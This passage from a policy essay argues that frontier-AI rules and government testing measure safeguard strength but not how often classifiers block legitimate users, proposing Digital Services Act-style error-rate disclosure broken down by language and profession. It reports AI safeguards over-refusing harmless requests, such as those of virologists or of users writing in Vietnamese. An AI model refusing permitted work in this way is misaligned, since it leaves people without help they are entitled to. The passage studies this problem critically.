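The revision lasted little more than a year. In January 2025, an executive order directed the Office of Management and Budget to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 version, which has no such formula but calls for agencies to describe separately how benefits and costs fall on different groups. Neither version applies to a company that sets its own classifier thresholds, but both offer a useful precedent, because an agency can publish the distribution of losses without agreeing on how to weight them.

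Current rules for frontier AI deal mainly with danger. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish information about a new model, including general restrictions on its use, and requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to assess systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to show that their safety measures are strong enough. Neither the act nor the code requires developers to publish how often their safeguards block legitimate users, or which users they block.

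Government testing has a similar emphasis. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the July change and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic reports no government test of how many harmless requests the safeguards blocked. It has promised to let officials test future safeguards before release, when they could measure both the safeguards' strength and how many harmless requests they block.

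The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, is a closer model. Platforms that moderate content automatically must publish indicators of their systems' accuracy and possible error rate, and the largest must break these down by official EU language. A similar duty for AI safeguards could reveal gaps like the one between English and Vietnamese in Gemma-3. It would also need to require a breakdown by profession or subject, because figures split only by language would hide most of what virologists lose.
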